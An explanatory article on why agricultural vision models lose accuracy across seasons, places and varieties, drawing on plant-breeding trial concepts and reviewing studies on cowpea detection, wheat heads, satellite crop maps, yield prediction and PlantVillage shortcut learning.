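# Why agricultural vision models fail across seasons and fields, and how plant breeders test generalization

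## What do agricultural vision models do, and what counts as generalizing?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. On farms, vision models use pictures from phones, tractors, drones and satellites to diagnose crop diseases, find weeds, count flowers or ears of grain, and map what grows where. Nearly all of them learn from example images that people have marked with the right answer, called a label. A training program adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model then analyzes unlabeled images from fields where the soil, weather, plant varieties and cameras may differ from those in the examples, and its accuracy often drops.

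Plant breeders have faced a related problem for longer. A wheat variety that performs best in one district in a wet year can do poorly in the next district, or in the same field a year later, so breeders grow their candidates in many places over several years before they trust a ranking. They have developed trial designs, statistics and official rules for these trials. Developers of other AI systems, who test a model in a few settings and release it into many, could perhaps borrow some of these practices. They would need to be careful with terms, because vision researchers and breeders do not always mean the same thing by "environment" or "generalize".

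### The tasks and their users

The simplest task is classification, in which a model assigns each image one label from a fixed list. *Detection of Potato Plant Leaf Diseases using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) presents a small neural network that sorts photographs of potato leaves into healthy, early blight and late blight. The user is usually a farmer, often far from any agronomist. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (Pagaduan, Occidental and Badilles, 2026) describes a phone app for cacao growers in the Philippines that works offline because most of the farms are remote. In field tests, its diagnoses agreed with those of expert technicians 84.2% of the time.

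A sprayer has to locate weeds in the image, so its task is detection (drawing a box around each object) or segmentation (labelling every pixel). John Deere's See & Spray carries cameras along the spray boom, scans more than 2,500 square feet a second at up to 15 miles an hour, and opens individual nozzles over the weeds. According to John Deere (2025), customers used it on more than five million acres that year and cut their use of non-residual herbicide, which does not stay active in the soil, by nearly half.

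The task has become harder as the product has expanded to more crops. The first version worked on fallow ground, where anything green is a weed. Later versions had to tell weeds from crops in corn, soybean and cotton. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) lists wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans as additions for model year 2027. The machine acts on the model's output immediately, without anyone checking it first.

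Breeders want counts of plant parts such as wheat heads (ears). *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset* (2020) explains that the number of heads per square metre is a main component of wheat yield, and that breeders have to balance it against the number of grains in each head and the weight of each grain. Measuring such plant traits is called phenotyping, and it is slow to do by hand. *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021*, by David, Serouart and colleagues (2021), describes an enlarged version of that dataset with 275,187 labelled heads from 12 countries. In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits*, Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026) do the same kind of work on cowpea flowers and pods, using cameras on a rover that someone drives through the breeding plots.

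Governments are the main users of crop maps made from satellite images. The US Department of Agriculture's statistics service, NASS, publishes a map that labels every 10-metre square of the continental United States with a crop or another land cover. One of the map's two purposes is to provide supplementary acreage estimates, according to USDA NASS's *Cropland Data Layers*. *SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Switzerland's agricultural research agency, lists subsidy enforcement, carbon accounting and environmental monitoring as other uses of crop maps.

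### What a test score measures

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings. The test set should stay unused until the end, because a score on images that guided those choices tends to overstate how well the chosen version performs. For a public competition, David and colleagues put 3,657 European images into the training set and drew both the validation set (1,476 images) and a hidden test set (1,373) from outside Europe.

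Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it misleads when one answer is much more common than the others. In an invented field of 1,000 plants, 100 of them weeds, a model that never reports a weed is 90% accurate. A better model that flags 90 plants, of which 72 really are weeds, is 95.4% accurate. That is only 5.4 percentage points higher, even though the first model finds no weeds at all. Precision, the share of flagged plants that are weeds, is 72/90, or 80%, for the better model. Recall, the share of weeds that the model flags, is 72/100, or 72%. Low precision wastes herbicide on the crop and low recall leaves weeds standing, and a farmer may mind one much more than the other. F1 combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 75.8% here.

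"Accuracy" can refer to different measures. In wheat-head detection there is no sensible way to count correctly ignored background, so David and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing correct detections by the sum of correct detections, false detections and misses. The weed model above, unchanged, would score 61% by that formula.

When a model has many classes, a developer can calculate F1 for each class and average the results. This average, called macro-F1, gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. In the Swiss crop data, the most common class outnumbers the rarest by more than 180,000 to one, so a model that never identifies tobacco loses almost no accuracy. That failure would lower macro-F1 over the 78 classes as much as never identifying winter wheat.

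Two valid accuracy figures for the same map can differ widely. USDA NASS describes the producer's accuracy (mapmakers' term for recall) of its US map as generally 85% to 95% for the major crops, while the map's overall accuracy across the crop categories was 75.4% in 2025.

Detection needs one more rule, for when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union: the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score exactly 0.5. The detector also attaches a confidence to each box. As a developer lowers the confidence that a box needs in order to count, recall rises and precision usually falls, and average precision summarizes that whole curve in one number. The mean over classes, with a required overlap of at least one half, is mAP@50. On varieties, places and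 years that its training data covered, the cowpea flower detector of Kamangir and colleagues reached a precision of 80.8%, a recall of 71.5% and an mAP@50 of 76.3%. (Mapping studies often report mean intersection over union, or mIoU, which applies the same ratio to the pixels of each class.)

Breeders use the head count, which none of these metrics measures directly. If a model misses five heads and detects five that aren't there, the errors cancel and the count is still correct.

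### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers who work with farm images often call it domain shift. *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in light, season, crop variety, soil background and sensor among the causes. If x is an image and y is its label, three things can change between training and use.

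In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the image, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, Switzerland had an unusually warm winter in 2024. Lauber and colleagues track growing degree days, a running total of daily mean temperatures above 0°C, and by 1 April of that year the total was up 53%. Winter wheat greened early, so a satellite image from that week showed a growth stage that would appear later in spring in training images from other years, but the correct label was still winter wheat.

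*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines label shift as a change in p(y), the frequency of each class, while each class still looks the same. USDA NASS's *Acreage* (2025) estimated that US farmers planted 5% more corn, 4% less soybean and 10% less cotton than the year before. Disease frequency can change much more. A blight detector might catch 90% of diseased leaves and wrongly flag 5% of healthy ones. In an epidemic, with half the leaves diseased, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. In a quiet year, with one leaf in twenty diseased, only about 49% would be correct, even though the model and the look of diseased leaves hadn't changed.

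(Textbooks differ here. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes label shift as a change in the labels with the images held fixed. Taken literally, that would mean that the same images now carry different labels, which is better treated as a separate case.)

That separate case is concept shift, in which the meaning of a label changes. Corn is the crop in a corn field, but corn that sprouts from last year's spilled grain in a soybean field is a weed, and See & Spray can target it. Researchers also create concept shift when they combine datasets. To match a collection of maize images, *Better than Average* (2026) relabels a second collection, with 16 crop species and 58 weed species, so that maize is "crop" and every other plant, including the other crops, is "weed". *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) reduces the incompatible label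 schemes of seven public datasets to a single class, "weed", before comparing the datasets.

Smaller labelling decisions also affect test scores. The plant breeders who labelled the cowpea images left out pods under two inches long, green buds, and flowers that had turned brown. A team that included them would train its model on slightly different definitions of "pod" and "flower". Either team's model could then lose points on the other's test for results that were correct under its own team's rules.

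In practice, moving a model to a new setting usually combines these forms of change. A new region, for example, has different soil behind the plants, a different mix of weeds and perhaps different local opinions about what to spray.

### Genotype, environment and their interaction

A genotype is a plant's genetic make-up, but in a field trial the word means one variety, hybrid or breeding line. The phenotype is what a breeder can measure on a plant, such as height, disease or yield. An environment is one location in one growing season, with its weather, soil and management, so the same station in 2022 and 2023 counts as two environments. *Data synthesis for crop variety evaluation* uses the term multi-environment trial for an experiment that covers several locations over several seasons.

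Vision datasets often use a finer unit. David and colleagues group images by acquisition session, which covers one site, one occasion and one camera system. Their collection has two sets of images taken in Tsukuba, Japan, on the same day with different sensors. A breeder would count both sets as one environment, but the difference in sensors may make them two environments for a vision model.

Genotype-by-environment interaction, or G×E, means that the differences between varieties change from one environment to another. These invented yields, in tonnes per hectare, show the case that troubles breeders most:

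| | Wet field | Dry field | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Variety B | 8.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

A leads by 1.0 in the wet field and trails by 0.6 in the dry one. Without interaction, the gap would be the same in both. The size of the interaction comes from simple addition. The overall mean is 6.9, variety A averages 0.1 above it and the wet field 1.6 above it, so addition alone predicts 8.6 for A in the wet field. A yielded 9.0, and the remaining 0.4 is interaction. (In a real trial part of that remainder would be luck, which breeders need repeated plots to estimate.)

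This is a crossover interaction because the ranking reverses. If B had yielded only 4.6 in the dry field, A would have led in both fields, by different margins. *Stability Indices to Deciphering the Genotype-by-Environment Interaction (GEI) Effect* calls that a non-crossover interaction, which is much easier to handle because the choice of variety stays the same. In the table, the better variety depends on the field, and a farmer on dry land who chose by the mean would pick A, even though B yields more there.

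Such reversals are easy to find in real trials. *A comparison of statistical methods for assessing winter wheat grain yield stability* reports that seven winter wheat varieties changed ranks across six environments. *Genotype by Environment Interaction for Agro‐Morphological Traits and Grain Yield Stability* found yield crossover among ten barley genotypes in seven of eight environments on acid soils in Ethiopia.

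### Three claims behind "it generalizes"

The weakest claim of generalization is that a model works on new images from the same field. To test it, a developer sets aside some of the images at random, so the test images share their varieties, weather, soil and camera with the training images. Many weed datasets can support little more than this claim because they often cover a single location, growth stage and weed species, as *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

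Some uses need only a slightly stronger claim. USDA NASS trains its map each year on crops that farmers report that same season, so the classifier only has to fill in the fields without a report. A Swiss agency that trains on past seasons and then maps the next one needs a much stronger claim, because its classifier has to work in a season it wasn't trained on.

Breeders develop new varieties, so they also need models that work on them. Testing this requires splitting the data by genotype, so that no test genotype appears in training. *3D Reconstruction and Knowledge Distillation to Improve Multi-View Image Models* (2026), which estimates the volume of wheat heads, used such a split on photographs of more than 80 genotypes in each of two years. A good score on this test is evidence that the model handles new varieties in those two seasons, but not that it would work in a third.

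For farmers, the most important claim is that a model works in new environments. To test it, developers have to exclude a whole place, a whole year or both from training. Lauber and colleagues leave out one year at a time, while the wheat-head competition held out other continents. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model would pass the other. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, also distinguishes between places absent from training and places that were in the training data but appear in different proportions in the test. Even a small study can show how much lower a model scores in a new place than on a random test. The potato model scored 98.66% on set-aside images from PlantVillage, the public leaf collection that supplied its training data, and 90.28% on photographs from farms in Banja, Ethiopia.

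Kamangir and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether the variety and the environment each appeared in the training data. The hardest in principle is a new variety in a new environment, which breeders ordinarily face in spring, when they plant untested lines for a season that no dataset covers.

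## How much accuracy is lost with a new variety, place or year?

Kamangir and colleagues tested their cowpea detector in all four of those cases. They photographed the plants at two California research stations, Davis and Kearney, in the summers of 2022 and 2023, which gave them four environments. Plant breeding experts drew boxes around 6,926 flowers in 992 images and 4,998 pods in 596 images. Every test used the extra-large version of YOLOv11, a standard object-detection network, with the same starting weights and training settings. Only the split between training and test images changed.

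The table gives mAP@50 in percent. Losses are in percentage points, relative to a baseline detector trained on data that covered the test genotypes, places and years.

| New to the detector | Training → test | Flowers (loss) | Pods (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four environments | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Genotype | all four environments | 74.6 (1.7) | 64.0 (1.1) |
| Year | 2022 → 2023 | 65.7 (10.6) | 51.6 (13.5) |
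| Year | 2023 → 2022 | 64.5 (11.8) | 50.2 (14.9) |
| Place | Davis → Kearney | 51.7 (24.6) | 51.3 (13.8) |
| Place | Kearney → Davis | 67.3 (9.0) | 48.2 (16.9) |
| Genotype and year | 2022 → 2023 | 58.6 (17.7) | 48.4 (16.7) |
| Genotype and year | 2023 → 2022 | 63.1 (13.2) | 45.9 (19.2) |
| Genotype and place | Davis → Kearney | 50.6 (25.7) | 53.8 (11.3) |
| Genotype and place | Kearney → Davis | 60.8 (15.5) | 45.0 (20.1) |

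Accuracy barely fell when only the genotypes were new. The losses for flowers and pods were smaller than the standard deviations of the scores (2.1 and 1.4 points, respectively). Accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points in a new year and by 9 to 25 points in a new place. Kamangir and colleagues conclude that a breeding program with little money for labelling should spend it on more places and years before more genotypes.

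That advice depends on how much the new genotypes differed from those in the training set. Nearly all came from one breeding population, which breeders made by repeatedly crossing several parents, so the held-out lines share ancestry with the training lines. The trial also left out 137 of the population's 305 lines because they would have flowered too late. A variety from another program, with a different leaf shape or growth habit, could reduce accuracy by more than 1.7 points.

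The type of error also depended on which site the detector was trained at. The detector trained at Davis missed more flowers at Kearney, with a recall of 58.1% against 71.5% for the baseline, while its precision hardly changed. The detector trained at Kearney had about the same recall at Davis as the baseline, but it drew more false boxes, so its precision was 68.2% against the baseline's 80.8%. The number of boxes equals the true number of flowers times recall divided by precision, so the baseline undercounts flowers by about 12%, the Davis detector undercounts them by 26% at Kearney, and the Kearney detector overcounts them by 7% at Davis.

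### What two sites and two years can show

With only two sites, the accuracy lost at a new place is just the loss from moving between Davis and Kearney. The comparison of place with year is just as weak. Averaged over both directions, detectors lost 16.8 points for flowers at a new place and 11.2 in a new year, but almost all of that difference comes from the move from Davis to Kearney. For pods, the average losses were nearly equal, at 15.4 and 14.2 points. Some individual scores are also very uncertain, such as the 2022 flower score from a detector trained on 2023, which has a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

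Kamangir and colleagues suggest that detectors transfer better from Kearney to Davis than from Davis to Kearney because the two environments differ in visual complexity. The flower scores fit this explanation, but pod detectors transferred better from Davis to Kearney, so the sites alone can't explain the asymmetry.

They also describe pods as more sensitive to shift than flowers. The losses in points give little evidence of this, averaging 14.4 for flowers and 14.2 for pods over the nine shifted tests. Pods start from a lower score, so their loss is somewhat larger as a share of the baseline, at 22% against 19% for flowers.

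The size of the training set is a more serious problem. Leaving out a place or a year removes two of the four environments from training, whereas the genotype test keeps all four. Kamangir and colleagues do not give the size of each training set or say that they equalized them. A detector trained at one station may have had only about half as many images. With fewer than 1,000 flower images in total, that could lower accuracy by several points even without any distribution shift. A simple control would be to train another detector on an equally small sample from all four environments. The large difference between the genotype losses and the place and year losses is probably real, but its size will remain uncertain until someone runs this control.

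Could a breeder have predicted the losses from the images, before labelling any of the new ones? To find out, Kamangir and colleagues passed the images through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They then measured how far apart the training and test embeddings were in two ways:

- The centroid shift is the straight-line distance between the average training embedding and the average test embedding.
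- The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They calculated it for each number in the embedding and took the mean.

They also measured differences in sharpness, noise, brightness and contrast, plotted all the measures on radar charts, and used the total area to measure the size of the shift.

For flowers, the measured shift was about 0.04 with new genotypes and at least 0.33 with any new place or year, so it separates the harmless change from the harmful ones. It is much worse at ranking the harmful changes by how much accuracy is lost. Moving from Kearney to Davis produced a larger shift than moving from Davis to Kearney (1.26 against 1.07) but little more than a third of the loss. Over the eight tests with a new place or year, the rank correlation between shift and loss is 0.40 for flowers and 0.14 for pods,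 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A breeder could use the measure as a warning that a season looks unfamiliar, but not to predict with much accuracy how many flowers the detector will miss.

### Wheat heads outside Europe

Each test used different images, so the cowpea losses may instead have occurred because the flowers at Kearney were harder for any detector to find. The *WILDS* benchmark includes an older result on wheat heads that deals with this problem.

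Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 49.6% on wheat fields outside Europe after being trained on European fields. The score uses David and colleagues' accuracy measure for wheat heads, averaged so that each acquisition session counts equally.

The same detector's score on new images from the European fields would have been a convenient baseline, but using it could have overstated the loss from distribution shift. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. If the test fields were crowded, even a detector trained on them would score lower there than a European detector scores in Europe, so part of the gap would come from the difficulty of the fields.

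So the creators of *WILDS* kept the test fields the same and changed the training images. They replaced some of the European images with images from the test regions, which kept the training set at a similar size, and trained a second detector on the mixture. It scored 63.3%. Crowded heads would lower both scores, and both detectors learned from about the same number of images, so neither difficulty nor quantity explains the gap of 13.7 points. The first detector lost those points because it had no training images from the regions where it was tested. (In terms of F1, which equals 2A/(1 + A) for an accuracy A of this kind, the two scores correspond to roughly 66% and 78%.)

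The 13.7-point gap may be a slight underestimate, because the second detector also had to fit European fields and both detectors used settings that the researchers had chosen for performance on unfamiliar fields. But the gap combines the effects of new varieties, places, years, growth stages and cameras, which the cowpea experiment was designed to separate.

The result also does not show how common such losses are, because *WILDS* deliberately uses datasets with large drops in accuracy. Its appendix lists five others in which the data clearly shifted but accuracy did not fall much, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different locations.

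Later models score higher than the original detector's 51.2% on the benchmark's official wheat test. *ExPLoRA* (2024) describes a general-purpose vision model, further trained on unlabeled images from the new domain, that beat the public leaderboard's baselines as well as DINOv2. These higher scores don't necessarily mean that the loss from distribution shift is smaller, because a better detector would probably also improve on the 63.3% from mixed training. Checking whether the gap has narrowed would require repeating the mixed-training comparison with the newer model.

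### Crop maps across countries and states

Prithvi-EO-2.0 is a foundation model for satellite images from NASA and IBM. Its crop-mapping version was trained on about 5,000 US samples to sort land into 13 classes, which include crops and other land cover such as forest and open water. It takes three images of each place, normally spread over the growing season. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, applied the released model, unchanged, to 37 scenes in 12 countries. No scene matched the training data in all three of region, cropping system and season.

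| Region | Scenes | Accuracy, 13 classes | Macro-F1, 13 classes | Accuracy, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 64.6% | 33.6% | 66.6% |
| South America | 7 | 55.2% | 18.8% | 66.3% |
| Canada | 9 | 45.7% | 16.2% | 64.9% |
| Europe | 9 | 40.2% | 24.5% | 44.2% |

Kolluru and colleagues describe the first accuracy column as a decline with increasing distance from the training data. That holds only if Brazil and Bolivia count as nearer to US farmland than Canada does. The regions are listed in order of their scores. If they are sorted by geographic distance instead, with Canada second, accuracy falls, rises and falls again.

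The macro-F1 scores don't fall steadily in either order. Europe has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest macro-F1. Canada has the lowest macro-F1 because a few land-cover classes fill most of the Canadian scenes. The model gets moderate accuracy from those classes but misses the rarer crops, and macro-F1 weights every class equally. The European scenes have a more even mix of classes.

The last column comes from a second analysis, in which Kolluru and colleagues merged three pairs of classes that the model often confused: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". Merging classes can never lower accuracy, so only the size of the gain is informative. Accuracy rose by 2 points in the United States and 19 in Canada. After the merge, with ten classes, the United States, South America and Canada are within two points of each other, and only Europe remains far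 behind. Much of the apparent loss in Canada was therefore confusion within those three pairs, some of which would hardly matter for mapping wheat.

These scores all measure agreement with regional crop maps, which contain errors. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) points out that the US map is itself the output of a classifier. The European map has a reported accuracy of 80.3%, so perfect predictions would score only about 80% against it. If that figure holds in the nine European scenes, map errors could shift Prithvi's accuracy by up to 20 points in either direction, putting the true value anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even 60% would not be a good result, but the possible errors make the 24-point difference between Europe and the United States much less precise than it looks.

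Using images from the wrong time of year can reduce accuracy as much as moving to another continent. For eight of the scenes, Kolluru and colleagues kept the place and year the same but replaced the growing-season images with images from outside the season. Mean accuracy fell from 63% to 36%, slightly more than the drop from the United States to Europe. At Urbana, Illinois, it fell from 76% to 10%, while the model's average confidence in its answers fell only from 78% to 57%, so the confidence score would have given users little warning. Kolluru and colleagues infer that much of the loss between continents comes from images taken at the wrong stage of growth. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only how much bad timing can reduce accuracy, and does not measure how badly timed the images in the other 29 scenes were. One of the eight scenes, in Romania, reached only 43% even with images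 from the right season.

A test over shorter distances is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (Shang, Das and Eldawy, 2026) used 2024 images from three separate areas in each of four US states, one for training models, one for selecting the best version and one for testing it. The scores were very low. Averaged over crop classes only, SpectralGPT's mIoU was 26.0% in North Carolina, 23.7% in Minnesota, 10.9% in Iowa and 7.5% in California. Prithvi reached 12.0% in Iowa and stayed below 4% in the other three states.

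Shang and colleagues' experiment can't support their conclusion that the models degrade sharply in a new region, because they never trained and tested a model in the same area and so have no baseline for measuring a loss. Prithvi's intersection over union for corn in Minnesota was 4%, although corn is common there and the model was trained on another part of the state in the same season. Faulty training would explain that score at least as well as geography would. The researchers ran each model only once, and they are still checking the results of a third model, SatMAE, whose crop score was 45.7% in Iowa and 3.2% in Minnesota.

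The results do support a narrower claim, that an average over all classes can overstate accuracy on crops. In North Carolina, SpectralGPT scored 44.2% over all 13 classes but 26.0% for crops, because forest and open water are easy to map. None of the models correctly labelled any winter wheat in any state.

### County yields

The usual measure of error for models that predict crop yield is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the size of a typical mistake. *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction* (Chakravarty, 2026) compared two of these models on corn and soybean in more than 1,200 US counties. MMST-ViT combines satellite images with weather data. GNN-RNN uses weather records, including those of neighboring counties, but no images.

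For each of three regions, Chakravarty predicted the 2022 county yields twice, once with a model trained on that region's data from 2017 to 2021 and once with a model trained on data from three other regions over the same years. Both models predict yields for the same counties, so this comparison has the same strength as the wheat one in *WILDS*. The second model had more training data, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain its errors. The figures are RMSE in bushels per acre.

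| Crop and test region | GNN-RNN: same region → other regions | MMST-ViT: same region → other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean, Eastern Uplands | 5.5 → 6.9 (+27%) | 8.9 → 9.0 (+1%) |
| Soybean, Heartland | 6.2 → 9.8 (+59%) | 10.2 → 11.6 (+14%) |
| Soybean, Northern Great Plains | 7.1 → 11.1 (+56%) | 11.3 → 12.2 (+8%) |
| Corn, Eastern Uplands | 26.7 → 27.6 (+3%) | 26.1 → 30.9 (+19%) |
| Corn, Heartland | 22.7 → 27.8 (+22%) | 33.4 → 34.9 (+5%) |
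| Corn, Northern Great Plains | 21.7 → 32.1 (+48%) | 43.6 → 50.3 (+15%) |

In five of the six rows MMST-ViT loses less, yet in all six it is the less accurate model in the new region. Its losses look small mainly because it was already inaccurate at home. Anyone choosing a model by its loss alone would choose the wrong one here. (MMST-ViT may deserve slightly better figures. When Chakravarty tried to reproduce its published results, the error for corn came out at 17.6 bushels per acre instead of 10.0.)

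Chakravarty also trained each model on one region at a time and tested it on every other region. Transfer again looks asymmetric. A GNN-RNN trained on Heartland soybean has an error of 19.3 bushels in the Prairie Gateway, a hot and semi-arid region, while one trained in the Prairie Gateway has an error of 11.4 in the Heartland. But the Prairie Gateway is harder to predict even for a model trained there, which has an error of 11.7, compared with 6.2 for the Heartland model in its own region. Relative to the local model in each test region, the transferred model's error is 7.6 bushels higher in the Prairie Gateway and 5.3 higher in the Heartland, so most of the asymmetry disappears. The cowpea experiment has no local baselines, and its asymmetry might shrink in the same way if it did.

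When Chakravarty left out whole regions in turn, many versions of both models had a negative R², which means their total squared error was larger than if they had predicted the region's average yield for every county. A model with a negative R² may still rank the counties correctly, for example if all its predictions are too high by the same amount. But some versions' predictions were also negatively correlated with the actual yields, so they tended to be higher for counties with lower actual yields.

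Geographic distance is again a poor guide to how hard a country is to predict. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) reports a test that left out one sub-Saharan African country at a time. Kenya and Tanzania, whose yields have almost the same distribution, were the easiest to predict. Rwanda was the hardest, although it borders Tanzania. Its average yield is 3,993 kg per hectare, far above the training average, and the prediction error was more than half of Rwanda's average.

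Yield models seem to lose less accuracy when only the year is new than when the region is new. Chakravarty found that when the models predicted 2022 yields for regions in their training data, R² and correlation fell moderately and the predictions were still usable in several regions.

Part of the reason may be that a model can score well without predicting how yields change from year to year. Most of the variation in yield is between places and persists over time, as *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026) points out. Suppose three counties usually yield 100, 150 and 200 bushels, and this year they yield 105, 140 and 205. A model that repeats the usual figures has a correlation of 0.99 with the actual yields, although it predicts none of this year's changes. The benchmark therefore adds a separate score for anomalies, which measures how well a model predicts each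 region's departures from its average yield. Governments need to know about these departures in a drought.

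## Why does a model that works in one field fail in another?

A new field differs from the old one in soil, light, weeds and weather at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. The cowpea losses between stations, for example, combine the effects of all these differences. Leaf disease researchers have traced one cause more closely than the others, partly because many of them trained their models on the same photographs.

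### Shortcuts in the training images

During training, a model can use any feature that predicts the label, even one that has nothing to do with disease. Researchers call an unrelated feature like this a shortcut. It stops working wherever it no longer occurs with the label.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes neural networks that distinguished healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves with a fungal disease almost perfectly. The networks had used the agar, a nutrient jelly under the leaf samples, which reflected light differently when the leaves were diseased. According to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), they did poorly outside the laboratory.

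The best-known case involves PlantVillage, a public collection of about 54,300 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops. Each photograph has one of 38 labels, such as tomato with late blight or healthy apple. The collectors picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors with a single camera. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained networks on most of these images, and the best one classified 99.35% of the rest correctly. They then collected two small sets of leaf images, 121 and 119, from online sources such as agricultural extension services. On these sets, accuracy fell to 31.40% and 31.69%, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

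Those scores are from the best network on each set, and with so few images, each has a margin of error of about eight points. The task was also harder than it needed to be, because the networks had to identify the crop, which farmers already know. When the crop was given, accuracy on the first set was still only 47.8%, compared with 22.5% for guessing.

Mohanty and colleagues suspected that networks might be using the backgrounds to classify the images, so they also trained networks on leaves with the background removed. Accuracy within PlantVillage dropped by less than one percentage point, which suggested that the networks didn't need the background.

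Six years later, Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. A standard classifier trained on those pixels chose the right class for 49.0% of the test images. The same procedure on pictures of handwritten digits gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The background pixels contain no symptoms, so the classifier must have relied on differences in how and when someone took the pictures, which Noyan calls capture bias. If a photographer worked through one disease on a cloudy afternoon and another on a bright morning, the shade of grey would be enough to tell the diseases apart.

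Cutting out the background doesn't remove capture bias, because the same light fell on the leaf. To show this, Noyan trained classifiers on a single number for each image, its blur. They reached 11.7% accuracy with whole images, 10.8% with backgrounds and 10.0% with leaves alone. These scores are weak evidence, because the most common class makes up about a tenth of PlantVillage, and a model that always chose it would also score about 10%. Mohanty and colleagues provide more direct evidence that removing backgrounds isn't enough to make a model work on outside images, though their result doesn't show why. Their best network on the first outside test set was trained on cut-out leaves and scored only 31.40%.

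*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) tested a network trained on a mixture of original images, cut-out leaves and leaves on random backgrounds. On a 15-class version of PlantVillage, the network scored 98.97% with original images, 96.62% with leaves only and 23.58% with backgrounds only. Always naming the most common class would score about 15.5%. Part of the difference between that baseline and the background-only score may come from the outline of the removed leaf, which can reveal the crop. The paper doesn't report the network's background-only score before the mixed training, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped.

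They also conclude that about 76% of the network's performance comes from the leaf, because the background-only score is 76% lower than the original. But the leaf-only score is only 2% lower, so the same reasoning would attribute 2% of the performance to the background and 98% to the leaf. The two figures for the leaf conflict because the leaf and background carry some of the same information, so no single percentage can divide the performance between them.

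In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained networks on whole images from eight plant datasets, then tested them on small patches from the corners and center of the test images. On PlantVillage the networks averaged 12.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 6.7%. This is far below Noyan's 49.0% because Noyan's classifier was trained on background pixels, whereas these networks were not trained on enlarged patches. Their low score therefore doesn't prove that they ignore the background of a whole photograph.

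Networks given only the patches beat guessing on six of the eight datasets, but unequal class sizes explain part of that. On DeepWeeds, a set of Australian weed images, accuracy fell from 51.7% to about chance when the researchers balanced the classes. On OpenSprayer, a set for deciding where to spray, the networks stayed above chance after balancing, so the patches did contain clues. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), matched units inside such networks to visual properties like edges and texture. Datasets with stronger background effects did not have more matching units, so this kind of inspection can't yet replace a background test.

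Labelling habits can strengthen a shortcut even when every label is correct. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) examines a dataset in which the boxes for mosaic virus mostly surround whole leaves, while those for the other five diseases surround individual lesions or patches. Wang ran a detector trained on this dataset over 5,156 images of cassava, maize and tomato that contained no grapevines. The detector drew 12,221 boxes and labelled 65.7% of them mosaic virus, although that class supplied only 4.9% of the training boxes. After Wang shrank the mosaic boxes and retrained the detector, false detections on the other crops fell by 66%. But when Wang enlarged the black rot boxes to whole-leaf size, the new detector drew no false black rot boxes. Box size therefore affects the strength of the shortcut, but it is still unknown why the shortcut favours one disease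 over another.

### Why the reported drops differ

Testing PlantVillage models on PlantDoc, a set of about 2,600 images, is only partly a field test, though many later studies describe it as one. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) explains that most of the images come from the internet, some show leaves in laboratories, and many carry watermarks.

The studies also use different parts of PlantDoc. *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) tests on 252 images, while *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) sets aside a fifth of the collection. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) describes a test on 1,968 images from the 21 classes that PlantDoc shares with PlantVillage. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) trains models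 on one rice dataset and tests them on another, using neither PlantDoc nor PlantVillage.

| Study | Outside test | Measure | Home → outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | 119 online images | accuracy | 99.35% → 31.69% |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen, best network | 252 PlantDoc images | accuracy | 99.77% → 28.57% |
| Nalwanga and colleagues, standard classifier | about 510 PlantDoc images | macro-F1 | 98.91% → 11.46% |
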